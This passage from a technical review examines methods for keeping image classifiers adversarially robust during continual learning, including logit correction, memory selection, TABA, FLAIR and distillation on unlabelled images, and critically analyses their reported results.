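Replay methods that forget less were not more robust. With 200 stored images and adversarial training, X-DER, an extension of dark experience replay, had only 25.13 points of clean forgetting in the class-incremental setting. Its robust accuracy was 16.82%, about one point below experience replay. Mi and colleagues attribute this to poor learning of new tasks. According to the paper's *Supplementary Materials*, X-DER was trained for only 10 passes over each task, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

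### Attacked new images push old classes down

Mi and colleagues explain the faster forgetting with the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. If $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $f_i$ is its probability, the gradient for an image with correct label $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}=\begin{cases}f_i-1 & i=y\\ f_i & i\ne y\end{cases}$$

For a wrong class, the gradient with respect to the logit is the probability the network gives that class, so a training step lowers the logit in proportion to that probability.

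Suppose the network has learned the classes bird and cat and is now learning deer and dog. It gives a picture of a dog a 0.05 probability of being a cat, and an attack changes the picture to raise this probability to 0.40. Training on the attacked picture pushes the "cat" logit down eight times as hard as training on the original would. After many such steps, the network gives "cat" a low score for anything that looks somewhat like a dog, including many cats.

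Attacked images from the memory have the opposite effect. An attack on a stored cat image raises the probability of "dog", and training then lowers it. But the memory has only 200 images, while each new task has 10,000. The algorithm draws a batch from the memory alongside each batch of new images. If the two batches are equally large, each stored image appears about 2,500 times per task and each new one 50 times. The network probably soon classifies the few stored cats correctly even under attack, so their gradients shrink and it learns little from them about other cats.

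As evidence, Mi and colleagues measured the size of the gradients that reached the classifier during training. Attacked images produced larger gradients than clean ones, especially early in each task. But any attack that lowers the probability of the correct class would have this effect, because the probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1-f_y$, and the total gradient on those classes grows with that sum. The measurement doesn't show how much of the gradient falls on old classes. An attack on an image of a dog might mostly raise the probability of "deer", the other new class, and do no harm to the old task.

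The difference between the two settings is better evidence for the explanation. In the task-incremental setting, the network only has to choose between, for example, bird and cat, so a lower "cat" score relative to "dog" doesn't matter. The explanation therefore implies less extra forgetting in this setting, and the increase was about 5 points, compared with 21 in the other setting.

### Does a small memory obscure the gradients?

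A small memory also hinders adversarial training. The network overfits to the few old images in memory, and the input gradients that PGD follows during training become biased. To show this, Mi and colleagues compared the gradient directions of robust continual learners with those of a robust jointly trained network. The cosine similarities were at most about 0.4, where 1 would mean identical directions, and were higher with 5,120 stored images than with 200.

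The comparison lacks a baseline. Two jointly trained networks with different random seeds would also have somewhat different gradients, and Mi and colleagues don't report how similar those would be. We can therefore conclude little about continual learning from the low values alone, but the improvement with a larger memory suggests that the amount of old data matters.

Mi and colleagues call the problem gradient obfuscation, specifically a new form of "shattered gradients". The term normally refers to gradient masking, but the results didn't show the large gap between PGD and AutoAttack that would point to masking. For experience replay with adversarial training, the gap was under one percentage point with 200 stored images. With 5,120, accuracy was 27.28% under PGD and 26.69% under AutoAttack. PGD found nearly all the adversarial examples that AutoAttack found.

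One result in the *Supplementary Materials*, however, could be a sign of gradient masking. For replay with TRADES and 200 stored images, the table reports 7.55% under RayS, which uses only predicted labels, and 15.53% under AutoAttack. But the RayS figure is labelled a "defense success rate" without a definition, and the clean accuracy of this combination had a standard deviation of seven points across seeds. With 5,120 stored images, the RayS figure was the higher of the two, as is normal, at 17.90% compared with 16.18% under AutoAttack.

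The reasoning is also flawed because a gradient direction can differ from the jointly trained network's and still be the right one to train on. Adversarial training needs the image changes that most increase the current network's loss, and PGD computes its gradients on that network. Overfitting to the memory seems a better description than obfuscation. The network learns to resist attacks on the 200 stored images, but this protects other old images poorly. Mi and colleagues don't report how robust accuracy on stored images compares with robust accuracy on unseen images from the same tasks, which would test this directly.

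### Adjusting the logits

To slow the forgetting, Mi and colleagues subtract a correction $v_i$ from each logit during training:

$$\tilde z_i=z_i-v_i,\qquad v_i=-\log\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}-\alpha_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of images of class $i$ in the memory and the current task together, and $\alpha_i$ is an adjustable constant. Rare classes get a large correction. Old classes have only a few stored images, so training lowers their logits more than those of new classes.

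In the second task of Split-CIFAR10, the network has 5,000 images each of birds and cats. A memory of 200 adds 100 images each of airplanes and automobiles. Leaving $\alpha_i$ aside, the corrections are about 4.6 for an old class and 0.7 for a new one. They differ by $\log 50$, so the correction divides the odds of an old class against a new one by 50. The table shows how this changes the push on the wrong class for two attacked images.

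| Attacked image | Probability of wrong class before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| New image of a cat, mistaken for an airplane | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Stored image of an airplane, mistaken for a cat | 0.40 | 0.97 |

The new image now barely lowers the logit for "airplane", while the stored image lowers the logit for "cat" more than twice as much as before. At test time, the network uses its ordinary logits, as the 2023 preprint specifies. This removes the handicap that the old classes had to overcome during training, which makes up for their small number of images.

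The constant $\alpha_i$ is meant to widen the gap between old and new classes further. It can't be the same for every class, because a shared constant cancels out when the logits become probabilities. Mi and colleagues give a value of 3.5 without specifying which classes it applies to.

The classifier has an output for every class from the start, including classes from future tasks. Those classes have no images yet, so the formula would give them an infinite correction. Mi and colleagues instead give them the average correction of the classes seen so far, which they call the future prior. They argue that without it, training would push the outputs for future classes down too much and make those classes harder to learn later.

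X-DER already takes a similar but more extreme approach, preventing new images from lowering the logits of old classes at all. FLAIR, covered in the next section, also separates the logits of old and new tasks.

### Storing images that are hard to attack

The other remedy changes which images enter the memory. During training, PGD takes ten steps on each image, and Mi and colleagues count the steps $k$ at which the network misclassifies it. They then fill the memory at random from the images that meet a threshold:

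$$\mathcal{M}\leftarrow\text{RandomSample}\left(\{x\mid k_x<\rho\},\,m\right)$$

where $m$ is the size of the memory and $\rho=5$. If an image first fools the network at the third step and continues to do so, $k$ is 8 and the image is ineligible. If it withstands the attack until the eighth step, $k$ is 3 and the image may enter the memory.

Images with a high $k$ lie close to a decision boundary. Many earlier methods tend to select such images because they mark where the boundary runs. Mi and colleagues argue that these images are often outliers when the memory is small, and that images farther from the boundary represent their class better. Under adversarial training, two existing selection methods had lower robust accuracy than random selection, which reached 17.86%. GSS, which selects images with diverse gradients, reached 16.67%, and ASER, which estimates how useful each image is, reached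 14.06%.

The count comes from an attack that adversarial training has to run anyway, so it adds almost no training time. With both remedies, one pass over the training data took 358 seconds instead of 356.

### What the remedies gain

The table shows class-incremental results on Split-CIFAR10, in per cent, before and after adding both remedies. ViT is a vision transformer, a different type of image network.

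| Network and defence | Stored images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | 200 | 28.18 → 35.68 | 16.94 → 18.16 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 200 | 22.42 → 43.34 | 15.53 → 18.35 |
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | 5,120 | 61.88 → 64.34 | 26.69 → 30.49 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 5,120 | 20.36 → 39.80 | 16.18 → 21.98 |
| ViT, adversarial training | 200 | 29.22 → 40.41 | 17.71 → 30.24 |

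The remedies greatly improved clean accuracy in most cases. Robust accuracy rose by only one to three points for ResNet-18 with 200 stored images, and by about four to six with 5,120. The ViT gained more than twelve points, and Mi and colleagues don't explain why it benefited so much more. On Split-CIFAR100 with 2,000 stored images, the remedies raised TRADES's accuracy under AutoAttack from 5.01% to 11.02%. On Split-Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they barely raised robust accuracy with 5,120 stored images, from 2.21% to 2.79%.

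The 34.17-point reduction in robust forgetting highlighted in the ICCV paper's abstract comes from TRADES with 200 stored images. In the same experiment, robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose by only 4.13 points, from 15.72% to 19.85%. The two figures differ so much because the remedies also made the network learn new tasks less robustly, so it had less robustness to lose. By the formula in the previous section, robust accuracy just after learning a task averaged at most about 68% without the remedies and 44% with them.

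The main results in the preprint match those in the ICCV version, but the preprint's abstract leads with a different number, an 8.13-point gain in robust accuracy on Split-CIFAR100 in the task-incremental setting. The *Supplementary Materials* are inconsistent about the clean accuracy of standard adversarial training with both remedies and 200 stored images, listing it as 35.68% in one table and 47.70% in another. The robust accuracies, 18.40% and 18.20%, nearly agree.

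### Which remedy does the work

Mi and colleagues also tested the components separately, using TRADES with 200 stored images. The table combines their results. Robust accuracy is under PGD-20.

| Components | Class-incremental, clean | Class-incremental, robust | Task-incremental, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.42 | 15.72 | 51.33 |
| Selection only | 18.21 | 15.50 | 59.50 |
| Correction for class counts only (α = 0) | 38.85 | 17.56 | 50.67 |
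| Full logit correction (α = 3.5) | 37.88 | 18.58 | 53.64 |
| Full correction and selection | 37.45 | 19.81 | 55.71 |
| Full correction, selection and future prior | 43.34 | 19.85 | 59.41 |

In the class-incremental setting, most of the improvement comes from the logit correction. The part of the correction that depends only on class counts gives the full gain in clean accuracy and about two-thirds of the gain in robust accuracy. Researchers have long used this kind of correction for datasets with common and rare classes. Much of the problem may therefore be ordinary class imbalance, which affects replay methods even without adversarial training. Applying the correction to a replay method trained on clean images would help separate the effects of imbalance from those of adversarial training, but the paper does not include this test.

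The constant $\alpha$ mainly affects forgetting. Raising it from 0 to 3.5 cut clean forgetting from 47.53 to 21.76 points. Final accuracy hardly changed, so the network again forgot less partly because it learned less. At $\alpha=7$, robust accuracy dropped to 13.89%, lower than with no correction.

In the task-incremental setting, selection alone raised robust accuracy from 51.33% to 59.50%, which is as good as the complete method. The logit correction can't do much in this setting because classes from the same task get nearly the same correction. The exact threshold for selection doesn't seem to matter, since excluding only the images that failed at all ten steps gave 59.88%.

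In the class-incremental setting, selection alone gave no benefit. Combined with the logit correction, it added 1.23 points of robust accuracy. This could be chance, because there were only three seeds and the standard deviations were nearly two points. The larger gains with standard adversarial training and 5,120 stored images are more reliable, because their standard deviations were below one point.

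### Attacking only the stored images

If attacked new images lower the model's scores for old classes, and attacked old images lower its scores for new classes, then attacking only the stored images should reduce forgetting. Mi and colleagues say this in the preprint and give the same gradient argument, but don't test it. Other researchers have perturbed replayed images to reduce forgetting.

Kumari, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective Adversarial Replay for Continual Learning*, deliberately move stored images towards the new task. Their method, RAR, first takes a trial training step on the new batch alone, which gives weights $\theta'$. It then pairs each stored image $x_M$ with the new image $x_i$ of a different class that is closest to it in one of the network's hidden layers. Finally, it looks for a small change that brings the two closer together:

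$$\underset{z\,:\;\|z-x_M\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\;\left\|\theta'_l(z)-\theta'_l(x_i)\right\|_2$$

where $\theta'_l$ gives the values in layer $l$. Two gradient steps are enough. The network then trains on the altered image with its original label. In effect, RAR finds versions of old images that the next update would make the network confuse with new classes, and corrects the mistake in advance.

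Kumari and colleagues tested this on Split-CIFAR10 with 200 stored images. The network saw each new image only once, so accuracies are lower than in most experiments described so far. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent and forgetting in percentage points. GMED, an earlier method, edits stored images one at a time, without pairing them with new ones.

| Replayed images | Accuracy | Forgetting |
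|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 25.7 | 51.3 |
| With random noise of the same maximum size | 28.5 | 41.9 |
| Edited by GMED | 30.4 | 39.0 |
| Attacked by RAR | 33.2 | 37.6 |

Random noise accounts for about two-thirds of the reduction in forgetting, so part of the benefit comes from varying a small set of images, but it accounts for only about a third of the gain in accuracy. Noise also helped much less when the method replayed the stored images that the next update would damage most. It lowered forgetting from 48.1 to 45.3 points, while RAR lowered it to 33.5. The direction of the attack therefore matters too, as the gradient argument implies.

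The proportion of attacked images can determine whether replaying them helps or hurts. Khan, Rasool and Bouaynaya (2024), in *Adversarially Diversified Rehearsal Memory (ADRM)*, applied FGSM to a memory of 1,024 images and replayed some of the altered images along with the originals. The table shows final clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 divided into two, five or nine tasks.

| Replay | 2 tasks | 5 tasks | 9 tasks |
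|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 80.26 | 75.97 | 67.62 |
| With 10% of the altered images | 83.95 | 80.59 | 74.76 |
| With 25% | 85.39 | 79.15 | 72.39 |
| With 100% | 82.86 | 76.21 | 65.39 |

Adding 10% of the altered images helped most on the longer sequences. Adding all of them nearly eliminated the benefit over five tasks and made results worse over nine. This is consistent with the gradient argument, because a network that spends much of its training on attacked images tends to lose clean accuracy anyway.

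These experiments measure how much the attacked images improve clean accuracy, not robustness. *Improving Task-free Continual Learning by Distributionally Robust Memory Evolution* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports that training on worst-case changes to the stored data reduced forgetting and, as a by-product, increased resistance to adversarial examples. Attacking only the stored images is unlikely to be a complete defence, though, because the network never trains on attacked images from its current task. Any robustness on the newest classes would have to transfer from training on the old ones.

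The same idea works without a replay memory. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (Honda, 2026) stores no old images, only the average features of each old class. During a new task, the method changes new images until a frozen copy of the old network gives them features close to one of these averages. The size of the change is not limited, because the aim is to imitate old images, not to attack the network. A distillation penalty then keeps the updated network's old-class scores on the changed images close to the frozen copy's.

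In Mi and colleagues' experiments, the network forgot faster when it trained on new images that an attack had moved towards old classes, because those images were labelled as new classes. Honda uses similar images as substitutes for old ones, and they reduce forgetting. In the 2025 preprint of Honda's paper, an experiment with ten tasks from a 100-class subset of ImageNet compared the method with attacked images, with the same images unattacked, and without these images. Average accuracy over the sequence was 1.9 points higher with the attacked images than with the unattacked ones. Using the unattacked images was 0.4 points worse than leaving them out, so the whole benefit came from the attack.

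## Keeping decision boundaries and a flat loss across tasks

A network can keep its answers on old images and still lose its robustness, so a defence has to preserve more than those answers. Bai and colleagues try to preserve the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the network's answer changes from one class to another. A later method, FLAIR, is designed to preserve the flatness of the loss around each input. One of the earliest studies of the problem relied on extra unlabelled images instead.

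### Training on images between old and new classes

Bai and colleagues start from iCaRL with adversarial training and 2,000 stored images. A distillation term keeps the updated network's scores for old classes on attacked images close to those of the previous network. iCaRL fills its memory with images near the average of their class. Bai and colleagues argue that these images do little to keep the decision boundary in place under attack, and that images close to the boundary matter more.

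Their method, Task-Aware Boundary Augmentation (TABA), creates more images near the boundary. Adversarial training attacks every image anyway, so TABA simply records which ones the network misclassified under attack in the previous pass over the data. It then takes one such image $x_o$ from the memory and another, $x_n$, from the current task, and blends the images and their labels:

$$\bar x=\lambda x_o+(1-\lambda)x_n,\qquad \bar y=\lambda y_o+(1-\lambda)y_n,\qquad \lambda\in[0.45,\,0.55]$$

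TABA adapts Mixup, an older technique that blends any two training images with a weight between 0 and 1. The network trains on attacked versions of TABA's blends alongside the usual attacked images.

The weights stay near one half to keep the blend close to the decision boundary. For example, if a linear classifier gives the old image a score of 1 and the new one a score of −1, it gives the blend a score of $2\lambda-1$. With TABA's weights, this score is between −0.1 and 0.1, close to the boundary at zero. In a deep network, the blend is not guaranteed to be close to the boundary.

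The blends also don't quite match the stated aim of maintaining boundaries from the previous stage, because they lie between an old class and a new one, where the previous network had no boundary. The boundary between two old classes, such as bird and cat, still depends on the stored images and distillation.

### Is it the boundary images that help?

Bai and colleagues tested TABA on CIFAR-10 in five stages of two classes each, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The "boundary exemplars" variant stores some images near the decision boundary in memory without blending them. All values are percentages.

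| Method | Clean | PGD, 7 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 67.17 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| iCaRL with adversarial training | 60.36 | 36.83 | 16.71 |
| … and boundary exemplars | 66.52 | 36.91 | 10.88 |
| … and Mixup | 46.96 | 33.11 | 20.36 |
| … and TABA | 65.97 | 38.41 | 19.74 |

Adversarial training provides most of the robustness, and TABA adds three points of accuracy under AutoAttack. Plain Mixup has slightly higher robust accuracy than TABA, but its accuracy on unaltered images is 19 points lower.

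About half of the images that withstood PGD failed under AutoAttack. The gap is 18.7 points for TABA and 20.1 points for adversarial training without it, so TABA didn't cause the gap. PGD ran for only seven steps, which probably explains part of the gap, and gradient masking may explain more. iCaRL's classifier could also matter. It uses class averages, so an attack on the network's logits would have the wrong target, but the paper doesn't specify what each attack targeted. Whatever the cause, the 38.41% is a poor estimate of TABA's robustness.

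Bai and colleagues' ablation, which turns Mixup into TABA one change at a time, gives little support to the boundary argument. Blending only images that the model misclassified under attack lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 20.36% to 15.45%. Requiring each blend to combine one old and one new image raised it only to 15.87%. Narrowing the range of blending weights then raised it to 19.74%. Nobody tested the narrow range without selecting hard images, which might have worked better still. Boundary exemplars also reduced robustness under AutoAttack, which fits Mi and colleagues' finding that a small memory works better with images that are hard to attack.

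On CIFAR-100 in five stages, TABA reached 11.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 9.99% for adversarial training alone and 10.03% for adversarial training with Mixup. When the stages had unequal numbers of classes, Mixup had slightly higher accuracy under attack than TABA (11.77% compared with 11.43%) but much lower clean accuracy.

Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, tried to reproduce TABA on CIFAR-10. Their version of iCaRL with adversarial training reached 25.87% under AutoAttack without blending, and adding TABA with $\lambda=0.5$ lowered this to 18.45%. The best weight, which gave 24.18%, was close to zero and so left almost no blending, since at $\lambda=0$ the formula returns the new image unchanged. This doesn't prove that TABA fails, because Cho and colleagues were promoting a competing method and had no public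 code to work from. However, TABA's three-point gain is smaller than the nine-point difference between two implementations of the same baseline.

### How FLAIR works

In FLAIR (flatness-preserving adversarial incremental learning for robustness), Cho and colleagues combine three losses. They use each training image $x$ together with its attacked version $x_{\text{adv}}$.

To learn new classes, FLAIR uses binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and applies it only to the logits of those classes. If the current task is deer and dog, a picture of a dog trains the "deer" and "dog" logits but not the "cat" logit. Ordinary cross-entropy makes all classes compete, so training on an attacked new image lowers the scores of old classes, as in Mi and colleagues' explanation of faster forgetting.

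A distillation loss keeps the old classes' scores on the attacked image close to the scores that the previous network gives the same image.

The remaining loss is meant to preserve flatness. For the network $f_t$ after task $t$, let

$$\Delta f_t=f_t(x_{\text{adv}})-f_t(x)$$

be the change in output that the attack causes. FLAIR penalises the distance between $\Delta f_t$ and $\Delta f_{t-1}$, the change that the same attack causes in the previous network. Suppose the previous network gave an image a "cat" score of 2.0 before the attack and 1.6 after it. If the updated network gives it 2.0 and 0.2, distillation on the clean image detects no problem, but the differences are −0.4 and −1.8, so FLAIR applies a penalty.

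A Taylor expansion connects this difference to flatness. With $\delta=x_{\text{adv}}-x$,

$$\Delta f_t\approx\nabla f_t(x)^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_t(x)\,\delta$$

where $\nabla f_t$ is the input gradient of the output and $H_t$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes curvature. Matching the differences therefore transfers some information about both to the new network, without the cost of computing either. The information covers only the direction of the attack. A network could match the old one along $\delta$ and be much steeper in another direction, although the attack looks for a harmful direction again at every training step.

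Double Gradient Projection, described earlier, also tries to keep input gradients stable, but it uses old images to restrict weight updates. FLAIR doesn't restrict updates directly and can work without old images. Without them, it compares the two networks on images from the current task, so it preserves how an old class's score responds to attacks on images of other classes. Only experiments can show whether this carries over to images of the old class.

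### Measuring lost flatness

To check whether flatness survives, Cho and colleagues define gradient forgetting (GF) and Hessian forgetting (HF):

$$\text{GF}=\frac1{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i}\left\|\nabla f_T(x)-\nabla f_i(x)\right\|_2$$

$$\text{HF}=\frac1{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i}\left\|H_T(x)-H_i(x)\right\|_F$$

Both measures compare the final network with the network just after it learned task $i$, using that task's test images $D_i$. Lower values mean less change. The table compares methods without a memory.

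| Method | GF, Split-CIFAR10 | GF, Split-CIFAR100 | HF, Split-CIFAR10 | HF, Split-CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 1.641 | 1.832 | 2.184 | 2.475 |
| FLAIR without the difference loss | 0.964 | 0.561 | 1.139 | 0.616 |
| FLAIR | 0.582 | 0.492 | 0.665 | 0.539 |
| FLAIR+ (with data augmentation) | 0.557 | 0.423 | 0.657 | 0.463 |

The difference loss lowers both measures by about 40% on Split-CIFAR10 but by only about 12% on Split-CIFAR100, where most of the improvement comes from the other two losses.

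These measures capture how much the gradients changed, not how flat the network is. If a gradient goes from 0.5 to 1.5, it changes by 1 and the network becomes three times as steep. If it goes from 0.5 to −0.5, it also changes by 1, but the steepness stays the same.

HF also adds less evidence than it seems to. Cho and colleagues used a ResNet-18, whose ReLU activations make its logits linear within each region of the input space. Any curvature in the output there comes from turning logits into probabilities, and it depends on the gradient and on how confident the network is. This may be why GF and HF rise and fall together in the table.

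Kim and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, also found evidence that networks become steeper as they learn more classes. They measured the average length of the loss's input gradient for class-incremental learners on Split-MNIST, and it grew from stage to stage. They attribute this to the finer boundaries that a network needs for more classes. Forgetting could produce the same result, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss also grows when a network becomes less certain of the correct answer.

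### Similar averages, different networks

The next table gives Cho and colleagues' results on Split-CIFAR10. Robust backward transfer (BWT) is calculated from accuracy under PGD-20 and given in percentage points. AdaAD distils the previous network's outputs on clean and attacked images, without separating the logits. LUCIR is a replay method that also distils the network's internal features.

| Method | Stored images | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Robust BWT |
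|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 0 | 18.98 | 16.30 | 16.27 | −72.36 |
| FLAIR | 0 | 43.64 | 18.42 | 17.02 | −22.09 |
| FLAIR+ | 0 | 44.22 | 22.42 | 20.46 | −24.66 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2,000 | 52.73 | 24.34 | 23.86 | −59.35 |
| AdaAD | 2,000 | 52.06 | 27.98 | 27.10 | −56.16 |
| LUCIR with augmentation | 2,000 | 61.54 | 31.09 | 29.81 | −56.48 |
| FLAIR | 2,000 | 63.81 | 30.28 | 27.65 | −12.08 |
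| FLAIR+ | 2,000 | 61.29 | 33.35 | 30.06 | −12.49 |

Without stored images, FLAIR is less than one point better than plain adversarial training under AutoAttack, but it learns each task much less robustly and keeps more of what it learned, while plain training learns each task well and then loses it. Plain training's average of 16.30% is consistent with a network that scores 81.5% on the last task and zero on the rest. The formula for accuracy just after learning gives plain training an average of 74% under PGD, compared with 36% for FLAIR.

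The 74% overstates how well plain training works, because a network that has forgotten every earlier class only has to tell two new ones apart, while FLAIR's network still has to consider the old classes. FLAIR's clean accuracy of 43.64% confirms that its network remembers some of them, since the last task alone could contribute at most 20%. Cho and colleagues also tracked accuracy on the first task of Split-CIFAR100. It stayed above zero with FLAIR and EWC, but fell to zero with the other memory-free methods as soon as training moved to the second task.

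Accuracy for each task shows the difference directly, but few papers report it. *Queried Unlabeled Data Improves and Robustifies Class-Incremental Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) does. The table shows the robust accuracy, in per cent, of two of the paper's CIFAR-10 classifiers under PGD-20. One trained on batches with equal numbers of images from each class, and the other on random batches, in which new classes dominate. The two classifiers also used different distillation losses.

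| Batches | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 25.45 | 34.05 | 19.90 | 5.15 | 6.05 | 18.12 |
| Random | 3.85 | 14.00 | 7.70 | 0.60 | 58.05 | 16.84 |

The two classifiers' averages differ by just over one point, but the one with random batches gets more than two-thirds of its total from the last task, while the balanced one is weakest on the two most recent tasks. The better choice therefore depends on whether the oldest or the newest classes need protection.

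With 2,000 stored images, FLAIR's lead under AutoAttack remains small once the competing methods also use data augmentation. FLAIR+ adds random changes to the training images, such as rotations and shifts in colour. When Cho and colleagues gave LUCIR the same augmentation, it came within 0.25 points of FLAIR+. With a different network, MobileNetV2, LUCIR beat FLAIR+ even without augmentation, by 29.00% to 28.07%. FLAIR+ had a clearer lead on Split-SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where it scored 40.10% and the best augmented competitor scored 33.16%. On Split-CIFAR100, it led by 14.43% to 13.61%.

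FLAIR's advantage is more consistent in retention, where it beats every other method in the table by a wide margin. But its 33.35% accuracy under PGD-20 is well below the 50.93% that Mi and colleagues obtained from a jointly trained ResNet-18 at the same budget.

### Does flatness cause the robustness?

Cho and colleagues suspect that losing flatness is linked to losing robustness, and the results with and without the difference loss fit this. The table shows results on Split-CIFAR10, without a memory, as FLAIR's components are added one at a time.

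| Components | GF | AutoAttack | Robust BWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 1.641 | 16.27 | −72.36 |
| Separated logits and distillation | 0.964 | 15.84 | −28.41 |
| … and difference loss | 0.582 | 17.02 | −22.09 |
| … and augmentation | 0.557 | 20.46 | −24.66 |

Final robust accuracy doesn't follow the flatness measure. Separated logits with distillation reduced gradient forgetting by 41%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell slightly. Augmentation gave the largest gain in robustness but hardly changed gradient forgetting. Without the other components, it had almost no effect (16.38%), presumably because images of the current task can't restore classes the network has already lost.

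Backward transfer follows gradient forgetting more closely, improving sharply when gradient forgetting first falls and again with the difference loss. But this doesn't show that one causes the other, because forgetting a class changes both the network's answers and its gradients. For example, a network that no longer recognises cats will also react differently to small changes in pictures of cats.

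The difference loss doesn't isolate the effect of flatness either. An updated network that matches the old one on attacked images, and on the difference between attacked and clean outputs, must also match it on clean images. A perfect fit to FLAIR's two old-class losses is therefore the same as a perfect fit to ordinary distillation on both versions of each image, so the gain could come from adding clean images to the distillation. Comparing FLAIR with AdaAD can't rule this out, because AdaAD uses both versions but doesn't separate the logits. A better control would keep FLAIR's separated logits and distil clean and attacked outputs as two ordinary losses.

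The ablation shows that distillation is essential. With separated logits alone, accuracy under AutoAttack was 9.23%, below plain adversarial training. Nothing in that version stops the old classes' scores from shifting as the shared layers change. With the difference loss but not the other distillation loss, accuracy reached 16.24%, so the two losses can partly replace each other, as expected if they carry much of the same information.

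Theory also gives reasons not to treat flatness as a guarantee. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, studied how the loss reacts to changes in the weights of a network's last layer. They proved that flatness there limits how fast the loss can change near a given input, but only in a local neighbourhood. For cross-entropy, their measure of sharpness at one input is

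$$\kappa=\|w\|^2\,\sum_j\hat y_j(1-\hat y_j)\,\sum_i\phi_i^2$$

where $w$ is the last layer's weights, $\hat y_j$ is the probability of class $j$, and $\phi$ is the vector of features that enters the layer. With two classes at 0.5 each, the middle sum is 0.5. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 0.02, so the loss looks 25 times as flat if nothing else changes.

The formula for sharpness doesn't include the correct label, so a confidently wrong answer is as flat as a confidently right one. Walter and colleagues found that attacks often moved images from sharp regions into large, flat ones where the network was confident and wrong. For a continual learner, low sharpness on old images could therefore mean either that the network is robust or that it confidently assigns them to new classes.

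FLAIR is less exposed to this problem than its name suggests, because its difference loss compares real outputs at the attacked image, up to 8/255 from the original, and doesn't depend on the Taylor expansion being accurate. GF and HF, however, use only the unaltered image, so they can miss changes farther from it.

Flatness with respect to the weights might also matter. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) measures it for the loss on attacked images as well as clean ones. If the loss on attacked images barely changes when the weights change, training on a later task should do less damage to robustness. FLAIR is designed for flatness around inputs instead, and Cho and colleagues don't test whether their networks tolerate weight changes better.

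### Borrowing unlabelled images

Without a memory, FLAIR has to use images of new classes to preserve old behaviour. Chen and colleagues had already tried to find better substitutes for the old images. They stored 100 images per class from CIFAR-10 and used them to search a public collection for unlabelled images with similar features. By default, the search returned 5,000 images per class, as many as CIFAR-10 has for training.

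The previous network supplies targets for these images, so they need no labels. In the robust version of distillation, PGD perturbs each unlabelled image to move the current network's output away from the previous network's output on the clean image, and training then reduces that difference. Chen and colleagues also apply the label-free part of TRADES, which keeps the current network's own predictions stable under attack. The table shows average accuracy over five CIFAR-10 tasks, in per cent.

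| Training | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 1,000 stored images, all classes together | 45.19 | 13.71 |
| Distillation on clean unlabelled images | 50.82 | 10.81 |
| Distillation on attacked unlabelled images | 61.85 | 21.67 |
| … and the TRADES loss | 49.25 | 23.86 |
| … and a combination of two classifiers | 59.14 | 40.15 |
| Joint training with all data | 83.21 | 40.39 |

Attacking the unlabelled images doubled robust accuracy, which is good evidence that distillation has to cover attacked inputs. With clean unlabelled images alone, the network was less robust than one trained only on the 1,000 stored images.

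Chen and colleagues highlight that their best result is only 0.24 points below joint training. But 16 of its 40 points come from the last addition, which changes how the system classifies at test time. The system finds the 50 stored or unlabelled images most similar to the input and uses them to vote on which task the input belongs to. If the vote favours the newest task, the system uses the classifier trained on random batches. Otherwise, it uses the balanced one.

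PGD can't follow a gradient through a vote, so some of this robustness may be due to gradient masking. Chen and colleagues don't describe an attack aimed at the combined system, and they didn't use AutoAttack. Without the vote, their best average was 24.67%, which they got by distilling features instead of probabilities. The joint training result is also a weak baseline, about ten points below Mi and colleagues' result with the same architecture and attack.

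The unlabelled images didn't remove the need for a memory. With 10 stored images per class instead of 100, robust accuracy fell from 24.67% to 17.30%. Searching for similar images worked better than picking them at random, although even random images improved robustness.

The main source was 80 Million Tiny Images, which researchers at MIT and New York University had collected from search engines. They took it offline at the end of June 2020 and asked others to delete their copies. It contained racist and sexist labels and photographs taken without the subjects' consent, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), the creators blamed automatic collection based on a list of nouns, and said the images were too many and too small for people to check reliably. Chen and colleagues ignored the labels, but this would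 not have removed the offensive images.

The collection also poses a scientific problem. CIFAR-10's images come from it, so a search for pictures similar to stored ones could return the training images that a continual learner is supposed to have lost. Chen and colleagues don't mention removing them. They completed most of their experiments before the collection was withdrawn and later repeated some with small versions of ImageNet pictures. Clean accuracy fell only from 74.37% to 72.57%, and they report similar robust accuracy, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on recovering the original images. However, ImageNet covers many of the same animals and vehicles, and a system that learns rarer categories may have no comparable collection to search.

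## Certified robustness across weight updates

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to a given image within the perturbation budget alters the network's prediction. Attacks can only disprove robustness, because a stronger attack might succeed where others fail. A certificate holds only for the weights it was computed with, so a continual learner can lose its certificates whenever it learns a new task.

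### Interval bound propagation

Certified accuracy, also called verified accuracy, is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and with a certificate. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If certified accuracy is 60% and accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget is 70%, true robust accuracy lies between the two.

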